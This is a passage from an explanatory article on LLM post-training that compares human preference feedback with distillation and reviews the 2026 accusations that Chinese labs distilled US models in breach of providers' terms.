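The small student model improved more when it learned from the human ratings through a teacher model than when it trained on them directly. Gao and colleagues suggest that small models have too little capacity to learn well from a single label per pair. In a separate test, DPO raised the MT-Bench score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.34 but that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model by only 0.07. However, WPO, which doesn't use a teacher, did almost as well as the basic teacher-based method. GPT-4 judged all of these results.

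Both methods in this experiment start from the same human ratings, so it doesn't test human feedback against distillation. The distilled student also took more resources to produce, because it required training and running a model eight times its size.

None of these studies compares human feedback and distillation at the same budget. Equal spending could produce datasets of very different sizes. GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost roughly $10,000, which would buy about 3,300 human-labelled pairs at $3 per usable pair, less than half the size of HelpSteer2-Preference. A fair test would start from one SFT model and one set of prompts, then spend the same amount on each of three training methods: human comparisons of the student's own answers, a strong model's answers or token scores, and a mixture of the two. People who had not labelled the training data would judge the results without knowing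 which model produced them, and separate tests would check for factual errors.

The answer probably depends on the student's strength. A student far weaker than the available teachers should gain more from distillation, because a student that gives few good answers produces few useful preference pairs. Human labels are more likely to be the better choice when the student already matches every teacher its developer can use, or when the teachers' outputs don't match what people want. To find where the advantage shifts, researchers would have to repeat the test with students of several strengths and more than one budget.

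## Observation of released models: what open developers use and the rules they work under

Developers have to choose a training recipe without a fair test of human feedback against distillation, and their technical reports show what they chose. In most leading open models, the feedback comes from other models and from automatic checks. Human preferences play either a small part or one that the developer does not describe.

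The automatic checks, which researchers call verifiable or checkable rewards, test for example whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs.

| Model | Human preferences | Models as judges | Answers from models | Checkable rewards | Feedback data published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | none in the preference pairs | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Claude and others, alongside answers by people | yes | yes |
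| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | none in the preference pairs | partly; other pairs ranked by model size | open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 | yes | yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA, 2025) | HelpSteer3 and public Arena votes | a judge trained on those preferences | several open-weight models | yes | most of it |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | undisclosed | a judge with written criteria | its own specialists; other sources undisclosed | yes | no |
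| DeepSeek V4 | a small set, size undisclosed | a judge with written criteria | its own specialists; other sources undisclosed | yes | no |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | in-house and public sets, details undisclosed | the model judges its own answers | Moonshot's earlier models; US agencies allege GPT-4o too | yes | no |

Every model in the table uses checkable rewards and some form of AI feedback. Only NVIDIA both relies on human preference data and identifies the data it used. The two models from the Allen Institute for AI have the most complete public records. Their preference pairs contain no human labels, but human preferences still influence them indirectly. OpenAI tuned GPT-4o with human feedback, so the scores GPT-4o gave to answers for Tülu 3 partly reflect the preferences of OpenAI's annotators.

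### Merging specialist teachers

In the November lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says that post-training recipes changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. InstructGPT's three stages set the pattern for 2022 and 2023. In 2024, developers such as Meta and the Allen Institute for AI added more stages and checkable rewards. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to the recipe. DeepSeek first trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, used the result to seed reasoning behaviour in a second model, and then trained that model with alternating rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning.

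The 2026 recipe splits the work among several models and then combines them. Xiaomi introduced it with MiMo-V2-Flash, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's latest GPT models among those that followed. It has three stages:

1. The developer fine-tunes one base model on example answers, to give it general skills and a habit of reasoning.
2. Copies of this model become specialists. Each one goes through further SFT and reinforcement learning in a single domain, such as mathematics, programming or conversation.
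3. A single student learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and a teacher scores each token. A programming prompt goes to the programming teacher, and a conversational one to the conversation teacher.

Training specialists separately and then distilling them into one student avoids combining rewards on different scales. In a single reinforcement learning run on every skill, a coding task might give 1 point for passing its tests and 0 otherwise, while a judge scores conversation from 1 to 10. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each reward, and a poor choice lets one skill improve while the other gets worse. After specialization, every teacher scores the student by comparing their token probabilities, so the programming and conversation scores are in the same unit. Separate teams can also work on separate specialists,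 and a failed run in one domain does not affect the others.

Training a student model only to match its teachers does little to make it better than they are, so Xiaomi's version combines the teachers' token scores with a reward for the final result.

These teachers are the developer's own models, trained from the same starting model as the student, so the method does not by itself mean that a developer relies on a rival's model. But another company's model could still have supplied the example answers in the first stage or the judgments that trained a specialist. Human preferences can also enter through the specialists. According to Lambert, developers train them with older recipes, which could include a reward model built on people's choices. The final student would then learn those preferences indirectly, as Qwen's small models did from larger Qwen models.

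The recipe is also expensive, since the developer has to train and run many models to release one. Lambert warns that complete, frontier-level post-training is quickly moving out of reach for open researchers. He cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while training base models fell from 67% to 7%. Checkable rewards are part of the reason. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at an instruction-following task took two minutes and one turn, while the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Where no program can check the result, laboratories rely heavily on language models as graders, which also need computing power.

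### How much developers disclose

Lambert writes in his book on RLHF that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In a later lecture, he says that very few do. The difference may depend on whether he counts NVIDIA, whose HelpSteer datasets he names as the largest recent releases. NVIDIA published HelpSteer3's comparisons, described how it hired and instructed the annotators, and used the comparisons to train Nemotron 3 Nano. But the comparisons cover answers from 17 other models. A closed laboratory would normally buy comparisons of its own model's answers, and no developer in the table has published such a dataset.

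Several things keep the data private. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid publishing it, and a developer that has spent millions of dollars on labels may not want to give them to competitors. Some of the data also comes from the developer's own users. Lambert notes that popular applications now show people two answers and ask which they prefer, or collect a thumbs up or down. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company trains on these choices or only uses them to compare models. A small open developer without a popular application lacks this source, so it often uses AI feedback or someone else's published reward model instead of human data.

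Secrecy also limits what anyone can say about closed models. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The public record does not support claims that leading laboratories have abandoned human labels, or claims that they depend on them.

### What a recipe can show about cause

A technical report usually can't show how much each training choice contributed to a model's score, because it describes one combination of choices and no second model that differs in only one of them. Suppose one developer distils from a teacher into a strong base model, and the result scores 80 on a benchmark. Another developer trains a weaker base model on human preferences, and the result scores 70. Distillation could explain the ten-point gap, but the scores would be the same if the stronger base model added 15 points and human preferences added 5 points more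 than distillation. Separating the two explanations requires at least one more run, such as the strong base model with human preferences.

Published recipes are also a selected sample. Lambert's list of models that merge specialists contains only those that worked well enough to release. A laboratory that tried the method and gave up would probably not write a technical report about it. Developers publish some controlled comparisons, but they choose which to run and which to report.

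The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes show that a developer can build a capable assistant without buying any new preference labels. Such labels might still have made the assistant better, and the recipes do not show that it could be built without any human feedback, because GPT-4o and the other source models had already learned from people.

Openness lets other researchers run comparisons that a developer hasn't run. Because Tülu 3's SFT model and preference pairs were public, Geng and colleagues could replace those pairs with pairs from two small models, and they found that the result was about as good. Nobody outside Xiaomi or DeepSeek can repeat those companies' post-training with one ingredient removed. An ingredient that a developer conceals is even harder to assess, and this is the main difficulty in the dispute over Chinese models.

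### What closed providers' terms forbid

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without its permission. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, summarizes both sets of terms and adds that distillation itself is not illegal and is common in many countries.

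A provider's terms are a contract, so they bind only people who accept them, for example by opening an account. Copyright law also binds people who never agreed to anything, but AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) point out that a model's output is not copyrighted. A provider might still have other claims, for instance over false identities or trade secrets, and those would depend on the facts and the country.

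A preference label from GPT-4o is model output, so OpenAI's terms apply to AI feedback as well as to copied answers. UltraFeedback, Zephyr and Tülu 3 all depend on OpenAI's models. Researchers who publish such data may have permission or fall under an exception, but a company that downloads the data to build a commercial assistant cannot be sure that it does too. It is also unclear how far the restrictions bind someone who uses the data but never had an OpenAI account.

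Developers can avoid restrictive terms by choosing sources that permit reuse. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA selected models with suitable licences. Many Chinese open-weight models come with permissive licences, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. Developers who merge their own specialist models avoid a rival's terms in the last stage of training, and those who use human preferences avoid them entirely if the answers being compared are free to use. A large share of the votes in the French government's arena don't meet this condition because they compare answers from closed models.

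### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it described the activity as a breach of its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

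| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the roughly 256,000 answers in UltraFeedback, which a university-led team assembled in 2023. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value, because one exchange may be a short reply or a long piece of programming. Some of DeepSeek's alleged requests had Claude grade answers against written criteria, in effect using it as a reward model. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek collected AI feedback as well as examples to copy.

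Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from technical records, and that industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It published totals and described its evidence but did not release the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported limits on chip exports to China.

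OpenAI complained too, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' output, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports a later accusation against Alibaba's Qwen team, which involved 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts and was larger than all three of Anthropic's combined.

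#### Kimi K3 and the timing argument

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and called this theft of US technology.

Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, joked in a reply on the social network X that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Shen reports that this was one employee's post and not a company statement, but China's government soon made the same point about timing.

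The timing is good evidence against the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable 5, because fifteen days is far too short to train a large base model and complete the later stages. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that Moonshot used some of Fable 5's answers near the end of training, because fine-tuning can be quick and a developer can start collecting answers on the day a model appears. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The timing is also no evidence against the use of older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

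#### Government action

The US government stepped up its response over the summer. AsiaOne reports that Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual-property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that Chinese firms could face financial sanctions and be added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

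In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That criticism is fair, though quoted training costs rarely include what a company pays annotators either.

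Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists the American models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its models, but it could not have used them for the R1 it released in January 2025. For Moonshot, the list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI itself let anyone download. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat each entry as established.

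#### China's replies

On July 27, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, a claim CNA reported in *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry also cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

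After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at Chengdu they defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitment.

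### What the Reuters documents add

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for its investigation of November 2026. They describe a practice that has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and workers who prepare the training material. AsiaOne's text gives three examples:

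- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further (November 2024).
- Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them (April 2025).
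- A team from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model to do this (February 2026).

The researchers described all of this openly in papers, and it closely resembles what American and European teams did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The documents are therefore good evidence that Chinese developers commonly train on the output of American models, but weak evidence about the covert campaigns that Anthropic alleges. Government papers encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not tell companies to distil American models.

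A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it saves computing power. A team can pay for one expensive answer, keep it and train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

#### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

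Public records cannot show how much distillation helped the companies Anthropic accused, because they do not separate its effect from that of other factors. One comparison is with ByteDance, which Anthropic did not accuse. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rival models, and several smaller companies that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken it, Stan writes. That would be expected if distillation gave them an advantage. But ByteDance also differs from them in its staff, priorities and products, and the ban rests on a single news report. A convincing test would be to retrain one of the accused companies' models without the answers from American models, which only the companies could do.

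In training experiments, student models have gained real ability from their teachers, most clearly on the kinds of problems their examples covered, so millions of exchanges about programming could plausibly improve a model's programming. But the results also depend heavily on the base model, and Claude's text doesn't supply the engineering needed to train one with limited chips.

### Theft or ordinary learning

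People who call the practice theft argue that a laboratory spends heavily to develop an ability, and a rival then acquires much of it for the price of some queries. They also object that the rival either agreed to terms that forbid this or gave a false identity to avoid them.

Anthropic also argues on security grounds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a developer publishes them. Experiments partly support the claim about safeguards. Student models can inherit refusals when their training data contains them, as ChatGPT's imitators did, but a student trained only on programming and reasoning data would have few refusals to learn from. Distilling for ability alone is therefore likely to produce a model without safeguards, though the developer could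 still add its own safety training.

Military use is another concern. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation may also weaken export controls, since a company that cannot buy enough advanced chips can train on the output of models built with another company's chips. Anthropic argues that this makes the controls more necessary, because large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips.

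The opposing view is that models have always learned from other people's work, and that closed laboratories did so first. On September 1, the US Justice Department supported OpenAI in its copyright case with the New York Times and other publishers by arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use. The advisory against Chinese companies came eight days later. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) concludes that Washington cannot consistently take both positions.

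The publishers' case concerns copyright, while the complaint against the Chinese companies is mainly that they broke terms of use and gained unauthorized access. On copyright alone, the distillers are easier to defend, because newspaper articles are protected and model output generally is not. A defender of the American laboratories would have to argue that a website's objection to having its text collected matters less than an AI company's objection to having its output collected.

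The claim that American companies distil Chinese models is true. Olmo 3 was trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, and Geng and colleagues trained on Qwen's. But DeepSeek had given permission. The comparison would support the charge of a double standard only if American developers had also taken output against the owner's terms, and the ministry gave no examples. Anthropic describes closed laboratories' distillation of their own models as routine, but that is no precedent for distilling a competitor's.

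Anthropic and the three US agencies call distillation legitimate, and China's Ministry of Commerce calls the technique neutral. The two sides disagree about whether the alleged campaigns took place as described and whether breaking a provider's terms should be called theft.

Open developers who are not involved in the accusations may also be affected. The agencies advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, so that the output is less useful for training. A university team that sends a closed model hundreds of thousands of similar requests to label preference pairs might look suspicious and could receive worse labels without knowing it. Sanctions on the makers of Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi would also make American developers wary of using the open-weight teachers whose terms allow distillation.
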